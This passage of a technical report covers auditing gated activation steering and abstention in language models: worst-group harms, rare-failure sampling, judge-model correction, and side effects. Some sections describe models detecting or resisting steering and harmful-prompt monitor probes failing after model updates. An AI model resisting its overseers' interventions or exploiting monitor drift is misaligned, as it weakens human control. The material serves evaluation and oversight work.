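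Suppose the margins of the easy and hard inputs in the example follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered so that accuracy is still 90% on easy inputs and 40% on hard ones. Withholding every answer with a confidence below 1 raises overall accuracy from 80% to 90%, but accuracy rises to 98% on easy inputs and falls to 32% on hard ones.

Jones and colleagues compare real classifiers with an imagined one that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores groups when deciding which to give. In the example, the imagined classifier would score 61% on hard inputs. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the imagined one on their worst groups.

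Training the models with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, reduced the disparities. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention. Abstaining improved accuracy on the worst group in every dataset, at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. Group DRO needs group labels during training, which designers often don't have.

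### What carries over to interventions

In the example, the classifier's accuracy on hard inputs falls to 32% without any answer changing, because it withholds a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. This can't happen when an intervention abstains, because the baseline's answer is kept and scored. An intervention can lower accuracy on hard inputs only by changing more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

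A misleading confidence score can still do damage. Suppose a gate acts whenever the model's confidence is below 1. With the same bell curves, it would act on the following shares of each group:

| | Share of failures | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy inputs** | 89% | 32% |
| **Hard inputs** | 62% | 74% |

On hard inputs, the gate is more likely to act on a right answer than on a wrong one, so it is worse than choosing inputs at random. It still looks useful overall because it acts on 73% of all wrong answers and 36% of all right ones.

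### Later evidence on uneven abstention

Later work suggests that the size of the problem depends on the data and the confidence score. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image models with thresholds meant to answer 80% of inputs. When they used the usual score on the bird dataset, which is the gap between the scores of the two most likely labels, the share answered in the worst-served group was 13 to 22 points below average. Using only the top label's score reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among answered images by about 2 points.

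The same change raised the error rate in the worst setting of NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six settings, by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a reference that ignores groups. With the usual score, the worst bird group had clearly more errors than the reference in five of six comparisons, but the worst NICO++ setting never did. Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known misleading features, so their results may not hold where such features are weaker.

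Adding random noise to a confidence score also evens out abstention across groups, but it makes the score less informative. Sahoo and colleagues therefore check whether an alternative score does better than the usual one with noise added. The alternative did not do better for one of the three models on NICO++. A designer who makes a gate act equally often on easy and hard inputs should run the same check, because the gate may simply have become worse at finding failures.

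In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set one confidence threshold to limit language models' average error rate on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups changed, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for finer groups eliminated these violations on one benchmark for two of three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Without splitting the questions by difficulty, violations rose to 11%. On a harder benchmark, one of the two models stopped answering, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

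To show that selective intervention doesn't hide failures on hard inputs, the designer has to measure recoveries on those inputs as well as set a separate limit on disruptions. A gate that never acts on hard inputs would meet the limit without fixing any failures.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstaining lowered the overall error rate but did not make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. Abstaining affected one standard measure of that balance about as unpredictably as abstaining at random did.

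### Errors that a gate or a vector can't reach

A failure may be hard to correct because the model lacks the knowledge it needs, or hard to detect because the model is confident. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied both problems in *HACK*, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts at the question, and as not knowing it if it was wrong in all six. They then reworded the prompts until the models made mistakes on some questions whose answers they knew.

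On trivia questions, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, but only 5% to 7% of the errors they made when they didn't know it. Most errors were on questions the models didn't know. Llama 3.1 8B didn't know the answer to 7,356 questions, and it made about 825 errors on questions it knew when the prompts resembled ordinary requests. At the measured rates, steering would correct about 6% of all these errors. The experiment used a separately trained vector for each kind of error and tested it only on errors, so it doesn't show how many right answers steering would make wrong.

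Confident errors are stronger evidence that selective intervention hides failures on hard cases. Simhi and colleagues found that some methods for reducing errors did well on average but failed disproportionately when a model was confidently wrong about something it knew. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also reports that existing methods had limited effect on such errors. An intervention might be able to correct them, because the model has the knowledge, but a gate that triggers only on signs of uncertainty won't apply it. A probe that Simhi and colleagues trained specifically to detect these errors did 1% to 5% better than general-purpose methods. The gate's training data should therefore include confident errors.

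An average can also hide harm on hard inputs. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered a reasoning model to check its work less often. On a set of school mathematics problems, this cut output length by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 points. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 3.05 points on average, but the loss ranged from zero at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 8.2 points at the hardest.

Vitenko tried to prevent the losses with a gate that withheld steering when a probe predicted that a useful check was about to begin. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84. But on 400 hard questions, accuracy was 1.0 points lower with the gate than with steering that skipped the same share of places at random (95% interval −2.7 to +0.6 points). The gate also saved less text than random skipping. Only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, so most of the gate's detections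 were probably false alarms.

Predicting whether steering will work may be hardest where steering is weak. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) studies a measure of how well a steering direction separates two behaviours. The measure helped predict success on individual multiple-choice questions, but the predictions broke down on datasets where the direction separated the behaviours poorly.

### MERA's zeros by task

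MERA switches steering off for a whole task if calibration shows no clear gain. Its results are consistent with part of the claim that selective intervention hides failures on hard cases. Hedström and colleagues report 12 scores for each task, where zero means that accuracy didn't change. Their main table and appendix disagree in some cells, so the counts below include both.

| Task | Zeros in main table | Zeros in appendix | Mean score in main table |
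|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | +0.28 |
| Spam detection | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | +0.38 |
| Financial sentiment | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +0.19 |
| High-school MMLU | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +0.03 |
| Professional MMLU | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | +0.02 |
| **All tasks** | **34 of 60** | **27 of 60** | **+0.18** |

In the main table, 19 of the 24 scores on the two MMLU tasks are zero, compared with 15 of 36 on the three simpler tasks. The appendix shows the same pattern, with 17 of 24 and 10 of 36. The overall mean of +0.18 greatly overstates the benefit on MMLU's exam questions, where the mean is +0.02, compared with +0.28 on the simpler tasks.

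Low starting accuracy doesn't explain the zeros, because some of the largest gains were on spam and sentiment, for models that started below 15%. On the simpler tasks, many gains left accuracy little higher than a model would get by always giving the most common answer. That strategy helps much less on high-school MMLU, where the most common answer is right only 31% of the time.

A zero can mean that steering cannot help, that it helps too little to pass the calibration test, or that it was on but had no net effect. With 210 calibration questions, the published rule requires a gain of about 13.5 points, so it would reject a real improvement of five or ten points. On high-school MMLU, four of the six models would have fallen short of the required gain even if steering had raised their accuracy to 31%.

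Abstaining was still sensible for many of these cases. On professional MMLU, fixed-strength steering along a logistic probe's direction mostly had little effect or hurt performance, with scores as low as −0.80. Hedström and colleagues count detecting such "unsteerable" tasks as one of MERA's strengths. They also publish the results for every task and describe MMLU as difficult to steer, so they don't conceal the weakness.

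### Correcting missed emergencies

A clinical study shows that many failures can remain even when a model's activations seem to contain the information needed to correct them. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two models 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an emergency or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, and Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through named medical concepts, detected 51.

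The researchers tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' internal states. The figures for Steerling-8B cover only the cases a doctor wrote for the study. The other rows are for Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
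| Setting hazard-related autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest steering vector gave the best result, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. A perfect gate would have kept the 4 detections that steering lost, but 60 of the 79 hazards originally missed would still have been missed, because steering didn't correct them. Most of the original misses therefore need a better correction or a different remedy.

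Setting the 20 autoencoder features most associated with hazards changed none of the outcomes, even at double strength. A table of results would show the same zeros for this ineffective intervention as for a gate that abstained on every case.

The benefit of the steering vector is less certain than it appears in the table, because the main results include hazards found and lost but not new false alarms among the 256 harmless cases. Qwen had classified 216 of those cases correctly. If steering turned 15 of these into false alarms, it would cancel the gain in overall accuracy.

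The scoring also relied on keywords and missed some valid warnings, such as advice to contact a patient's healthcare provider. A refined version raised Qwen's original detection rate from 45% to 73% and cut the number of missed hazards from 79 to about 39. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But some apparent corrections may only have reworded a warning that was already there.

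They also report that a probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, and conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge it fails to use. This conclusion may be too strong, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only where a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

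### When abstaining is a reasonable answer

In the example of 1,000 inputs, removing the intervention would lose 38 correct answers overall, one of them on a hard input. Abstaining causes no new failures, and an intervention that helps only on easy inputs can still be worth having. Forcing it to act on hard inputs would be a mistake if it breaks more of those answers than it fixes.

When a gate abstains on a hard case, the system can also try another remedy, such as looking up a fact the model lacks. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe to flag likely errors for human review instead of correcting them automatically. But a record of abstentions helps only if it includes why the gate abstained, since the gate may have predicted either that the baseline would be right or that it would fail in a way the intervention can't fix.

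These two reasons for abstaining produce very different lists of skipped inputs. In the bell-curve example, the gate abstains on about 564 of the 1,000 inputs because the model is confident, and about 10% of those answers are wrong. A reviewer would find errors half as often on that list as in a random sample of inputs. In the earlier example of four risk bands, if the gate skipped the highest-risk band because the intervention couldn't help there, nine out of ten answers on the reviewer's list would be wrong.

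*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a rule with a similar purpose for classifiers, which abstain only when the data provide enough evidence to reject both possible predictions. Low confidence alone doesn't trigger an abstention, so abstentions identify subgroups for which no consistent prediction is possible.

Someone also has to handle the flagged cases well. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using uncertain predictions in decisions about loans and reoffending: withholding the prediction from the decision-maker, or showing it with a warning. The paper argues that showing it with a warning is legally preferable in the UK, because withholding predictions could push members of under-represented groups into slower and less consistent manual decisions.

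A warning could be added when an intervention abstains and leaves the model's answer in place, but Sargeant and colleagues say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. People often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) identifies another risk, that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse not to serve certain people.

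The charge is therefore right when the gate abstains on failures the intervention could have corrected, when people rely on an average that doesn't apply to hard inputs, or when the designer does nothing further about the inputs on which the gate abstains. Suppose reviewers examined all 200 hard inputs in the first example and corrected three quarters of the 119 remaining failures without breaking any right answers. They would fix about 89 answers, more than twice as many as the intervention did.

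The defence of selective intervention is right when trials show that intervening on hard inputs would do more harm than good, and the designer reports the results for those inputs separately. It is then best not to intervene on them, even if the unmodified model is still too unreliable to use on them without another safeguard.

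## Auditing and reporting what the intervention did and did not do

A reviewer of a finished system sees only one outcome for each live input. The reviewer can rerun a random sample of the inputs where the gate acted, with the intervention off, to see what the unmodified model would have answered. Rerunning a random sample of the inputs where it abstained, with the intervention on, shows whether acting would have helped.

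### Logging the gate's decisions

The log needs an entry for every input, including those on which the gate abstained. Each entry should record the gate's score, the threshold in force, how strongly the intervention acted, the versions of the model and the intervention, and anything else needed to rerun the input. For a token-level gate, it should also record the first token at which the gate acted.

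A reviewer can use the scores to calculate how often the gate would have acted at a different threshold, and to sample more cases near the current one. If privacy rules forbid storing every input, the system can log the scores for all inputs and keep the text of only a random sample.

### Two random samples

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about documents. A steering vector pushes the model to rely on the document instead of its memory, and a probe determines when to apply the vector. In one month, the probe applied it to 12,000 of 100,000 questions and abstained on the other 88,000. A reviewer draws 1,000 questions at random from each group, then runs the model without the vector on the first sample and with it on the second.

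| | Acted on: sample of 1,000 | Acted on: estimate for 12,000 | Abstained: sample of 1,000 | Abstained: estimate for 88,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline wrong** | 600 | 7,200 | 100 | 8,800 |
| **Intervention corrects the answer** | 180 | 2,160 | 15 | 1,320 |
| **Intervention breaks the answer** | 10 | 120 | 40 | 3,520 |

Each sampled question represents 12 questions in the first group and 88 in the second. In the first group, the intervention produced an estimated 2,160 recoveries and 120 disruptions. That is a net gain of 2.0 points of accuracy, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 2.3. In the second group, the gate prevented an estimated 1,320 recoveries and 3,520 disruptions. With the vector always on, the assistant would have done slightly worse than the baseline, with 3,480 recoveries and 3,640 disruptions. Failure coverage is 7,200 out of 16,000, or 45%.

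The estimate of missed recoveries is based on only 15 questions, so the true number could be anywhere from about 740 to 2,200. Abstaining changes nothing, so the live system's net effect depends only on the inputs the gate acted on. A reviewer worried about harm should therefore sample more of those inputs, while one who suspects the gate abstains too often should sample more abstentions.

Abstentions with scores just below the threshold are especially useful to sample. The reviewer might check one in 20 of those and one in 100 of the rest, counting each checked question as 20 or 100 questions, respectively, in the totals. If acting on the questions just below the threshold would have fixed more answers than it broke, the threshold is too high.

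When a reviewer reruns a conversation, only the next reply is comparable, because the user's later messages respond to the reply they actually received. Rerunning an agent requires a copy of its environment so that it doesn't, for example, send a second email. If the outcome depends on what users do next, the reviewer needs a live experiment that randomly switches the intervention off for, say, 2% of the inputs on which the gate would have acted. Such an experiment is unsuitable for a filter against dangerous requests, where a shadow deployment before launch is safer.

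The reviewer should also rerun some of the inputs on which the gate abstained, with the whole system in place and greedy decoding. If the output differs from the baseline's, the system is still changing the model's behavior when the gate abstains.

### How many cases a rare harm requires

If an intervention harms a share $h$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ random inputs is $(1-h)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

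$$h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no harm in 300 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the harm rate is below about 1%. At the assistant's volume, that could still mean almost 1,000 broken answers a month. If the 300 were ordinary inputs, the gate would have acted on only about 36 of them, so as many as 8% of its actions could still be harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried, so a small test can miss failures that are certain to occur in use.

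If the reviewer expects disruptions in one input in a thousand, as in the invented system, the number of cases needed depends on what they want to show.

| Aim | Random inputs | Inputs the gate acted on |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one disruption | 3,000 | 360 |
| Showing that the rate is below two in a thousand | 9,700 | 1,170 |
| Estimating the rate to within about half its value | 15,400 | 1,800 |
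| Estimating the rate to within about a fifth of its value | 96,000 | 11,400 |

For the second aim, the system passes if the sample contains no more than 12 disruptions, and a system with the expected rate has about an 82% chance of passing. The numbers in the last column are smaller because all the disruptions occur in the 12% of inputs on which the gate acts, where the rate is one in 120. This reduction requires a closed gate to leave the model exactly as it was, so it doesn't apply to a soft gate that never fully closes or to an edit written into the weights.

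As harms get rarer, counting them soon becomes impractical. One direct test in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found 8 failures in 100,000 runs, and even that many runs left a 95% interval of about 3 to 16 per 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines steering with rare-event statistics to estimate how often a model gives a harmful output, using 5% of the samples that repeated sampling alone would need. The method estimates the risk for a given query, so the tester still has to find the queries that matter.

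### When another model scores the answers

Audits of this size often use a language model as judge, and its mistakes can outnumber the disruptions. Suppose the judge flags 90% of real disruptions and wrongly flags 1% of other cases. In 10,000 inputs with ten disruptions, it flags about 109 cases, of which only nine are real, so the measured disruption rate is about eleven times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction. If $f$ is the share of cases the judge flags, $t$ the share of real disruptions it flags and $s$ the share of other cases it clears, the corrected rate is

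$$\hat h = \frac{f + s - 1}{t + s - 1}$$

Here that gives (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89, or 0.1%, which is right. However, the reviewer has to estimate $s$ from cases that people have labelled. With 1,000 such cases, the standard error of $s$ is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the rate the reviewer is trying to measure. For rare harms, a better method is to have a person read all 109 flagged cases, then divide the number of real disruptions by 0.9 to allow for those the judge missed.

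A judge may also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same correction for both can then mislead. Steering can change an answer's style as well as its content, so the reviewer should check the judge's accuracy separately on steered and unsteered answers.

### Effects beyond the target

Counting right and wrong answers misses other changes in a model's behaviour, such as how it writes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured these changes across 67 behaviours, from humour to strictness in refusing, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each behaviour that steering could reliably change, the researchers generated replies to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. A judge model then rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, most of them on a four-point scale. The side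 effect on a behaviour is the change in its rating from the weakest to the strongest steering.

Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed significant effects, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. On one model, the largest effect was more than one point. Random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points.

The similarity in direction between two steering vectors, which designers sometimes use to predict side effects, explained at most 23% of the variation in those effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects can depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs 18% to 26% of the time. A vector's similarity to the refusal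 direction also did not predict its effect on refusals.

The researchers' own forecast uses only unsteered text. They learn from ordinary replies how activations at the steered layer relate to activations a few layers later. They then pass the steering vector through that relationship and measure how far the result points along a probe for each of the other behaviours. Among the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

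The forecast is useful for choosing what to test first, but it can't show that an intervention is safe, because the tenth of cases it flagged contained only 18% to 23% of the truly large effects. Plain similarity predicted the direction correctly in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference in accuracy between the two methods could be due to chance.

These experiments steered every token of every reply. A gate that fully closes limits side effects to the inputs where it opens, so the reviewer can look for them in the answer pairs already generated for the first sample. The reviewer can then use a control set to measure how often the gate opens on unrelated inputs.

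### Long answers and models that resist steering

Designers often calibrate gates on one-word answers or short passages, but steering can work differently in longer text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models practical questions while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They set the steering strength so that a first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again while the steering was still on. In one reply about calculating probability, it first described body positions, then corrected itself and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

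Llama restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and no model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering.

The model seems to restart mainly in response to its own off-topic text. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama the opening of an off-topic reply to continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When they steered the model on the same prompts, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

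Recent on-topic text also helps the model stay on topic, but it explains only about half of the improvement. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it continued after its own correction.

A gate calibrated on the first few tokens can't account for any of this, because the model has not yet written anything to react to. Over a full answer, steering may be weaker than it was in calibration, and the user may see a false start followed by a correction. When the researchers told Llama to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A new system prompt could therefore change a vector's effect even if the vector stays the same.

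This steering was deliberately irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't show that models resist useful steering, such as towards refusing harmful requests. McKenzie and colleagues warn that models might resist useful steering too, because a model can't distinguish the two kinds. But models that can detect steering don't necessarily resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to detect steering, and they did so with success rates of up to 95.5% for concepts absent from training. After this training, steering affected their answers to factual questions more, by 4 to 25 points.

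Steering can also fade without a visible restart. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tuned steering on the first turn of a conversation and then ran it for 20 turns. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% with a standard mean-difference vector, and from 93% to 80% with their own method.

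In contrast, Vitenko found no fading when steering a reasoning model to express less doubt. The vector removed 99% to 100% of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. This may be partly because the method adds the vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. Since results differ so much between methods, the reviewer should test answers and conversations as long as those in actual use, and score the later parts separately.

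### What voids a calibration

A fixed threshold can stop working when the model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model without changing the probes or thresholds. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts as before. In the worst case, an update from a base Mistral model to its chat version, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Another Mistral update instead reduced the share of harmful prompts detected from 73.8% to 36.5%.

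The probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even though many more prompts pass the threshold. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that the ranking often gets worse too. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. Duan recommends rechecking probes after every fine-tune.

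A shifted threshold is fairly simple to fix. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold at the top 1% of scores. In all nine comparisons where they tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, which fell from 39.6% to 35.1% after the worst update.

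Resetting the threshold using live traffic is riskier than using stored prompts. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic during an update, a method that kept the threshold at the same rank among live scores detected 21% to 32% of them. Resetting on stored prompts detected 35% to 72%.

For an intervention, resetting the threshold is only half the job, because the new model may also respond differently to the steering vector.

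Stored prompts help identify the cause of a change in scores. Their scores move only if something in the model has changed, so a change in the live scores alone means the inputs have changed.

| Event | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **New model version** | Scores on stored prompts shift, even if AUROC does not | Reset the threshold on stored prompts and repeat the paired test |
| **New population of users** | The live action rate or score distribution shifts, while stored prompts score as before | Label a new calibration set from current traffic |
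| **Second intervention added** | Scores on stored prompts shift when it is switched on, or the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects | Test the model with neither, each alone, and both |
| **Feedback into the gate's own data** | The action rate falls after retraining, but the baseline's failure rate in random audits does not | Retrain only on answers produced with the intervention off |

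A second intervention can interfere with the gate directly. For example, a vector added at layer 10 changes the activations that a probe reads at layer 15. The two interventions may also correct the same answers. If one gains 20 correct answers per thousand, the other gains 15, and both together gain 18, using both is worse than using the first alone.

Feedback from the intervention into later training data is harder to notice. In the invented system, the vector corrects 2,160 answers a month that would otherwise be wrong. If the team trains its next gate on the logged outcomes, the gate will classify such questions as safe and abstain on them, and the model will get them wrong again.

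None of these signs is certain to appear. New users might trigger the gate as often as the old ones and still benefit less from the vector. Only another pair of random samples would show that, so the reviewer should repeat the audit on a fixed schedule.

### A filled-in report

The following report covers the invented assistant. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| **System** | Document assistant with a gated steering vector, version 1.3 |
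| **Model** | Release 4.2, system prompt of 1 October 2026 |
| **Period and report date** | 1–30 November 2026, reported 4 December 2026 |
| **Baseline** | Same model and prompt with the vector off |
| **Right answer** | Agrees with the document, as judged by a person |
| **Threshold** | 0.62, set on 12 October 2026 with 5,000 labelled questions |
| **Action rate** | 12.0% of 100,000 questions |
| **Audit** | 1,000 questions acted on and 1,000 abstentions, drawn at random |
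| **Baseline failure rate** | 16.0% |
| **Failure coverage** | 45% (40% to 50%) |
| **Recoveries** | 2,160 (1,870 to 2,450), or 13.5% of baseline failures |
| **Disruptions** | 120 (60 to 220), or 0.14% of baseline successes |
| **Net effect** | +2.0 points (1.7 to 2.3) |
| **Missed recoveries** | 1,320 (740 to 2,200) |
| **Control-set change** | Gate opened on 5 of 2,000 unrelated prompts, and 3 answers changed |
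| **Side effects where the gate acted** | Answers 9% shorter, no new refusals in 1,000 pairs |
| **Long conversations** | Vector corrected 32% of the failures it acted on in turns 1–5, and 24% after turn 15 |
| **Recalibrate if** | The model, system prompt or another intervention changes, or the weekly action rate leaves 10% to 14% |

The company defined difficulty before the audit, by whether the answer is in one passage of the document or spread over several.

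| | One passage | Several passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| **Action rate** | 9% | 24% |
| **Accuracy without the intervention** | 92.2% | 51.2% |
| **Accuracy with the intervention** | 94.4% | 52.6% |
| **Failure coverage** | 65% | 32% |
| **Recoveries** | 1,800 | 360 |
| **Disruptions** | 48 | 72 |
| **Missed recoveries** | 264 | 1,056 |
| **Disruptions avoided** | 2,464 | 1,056 |

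We recommend keeping the intervention on without lowering the threshold for questions that need several passages, because the vector would have fixed 12 of the skipped answers in the sample and broken another 12. The assistant still gets 47% of these multi-passage questions wrong, so we also recommend showing users a warning and testing a better document search.
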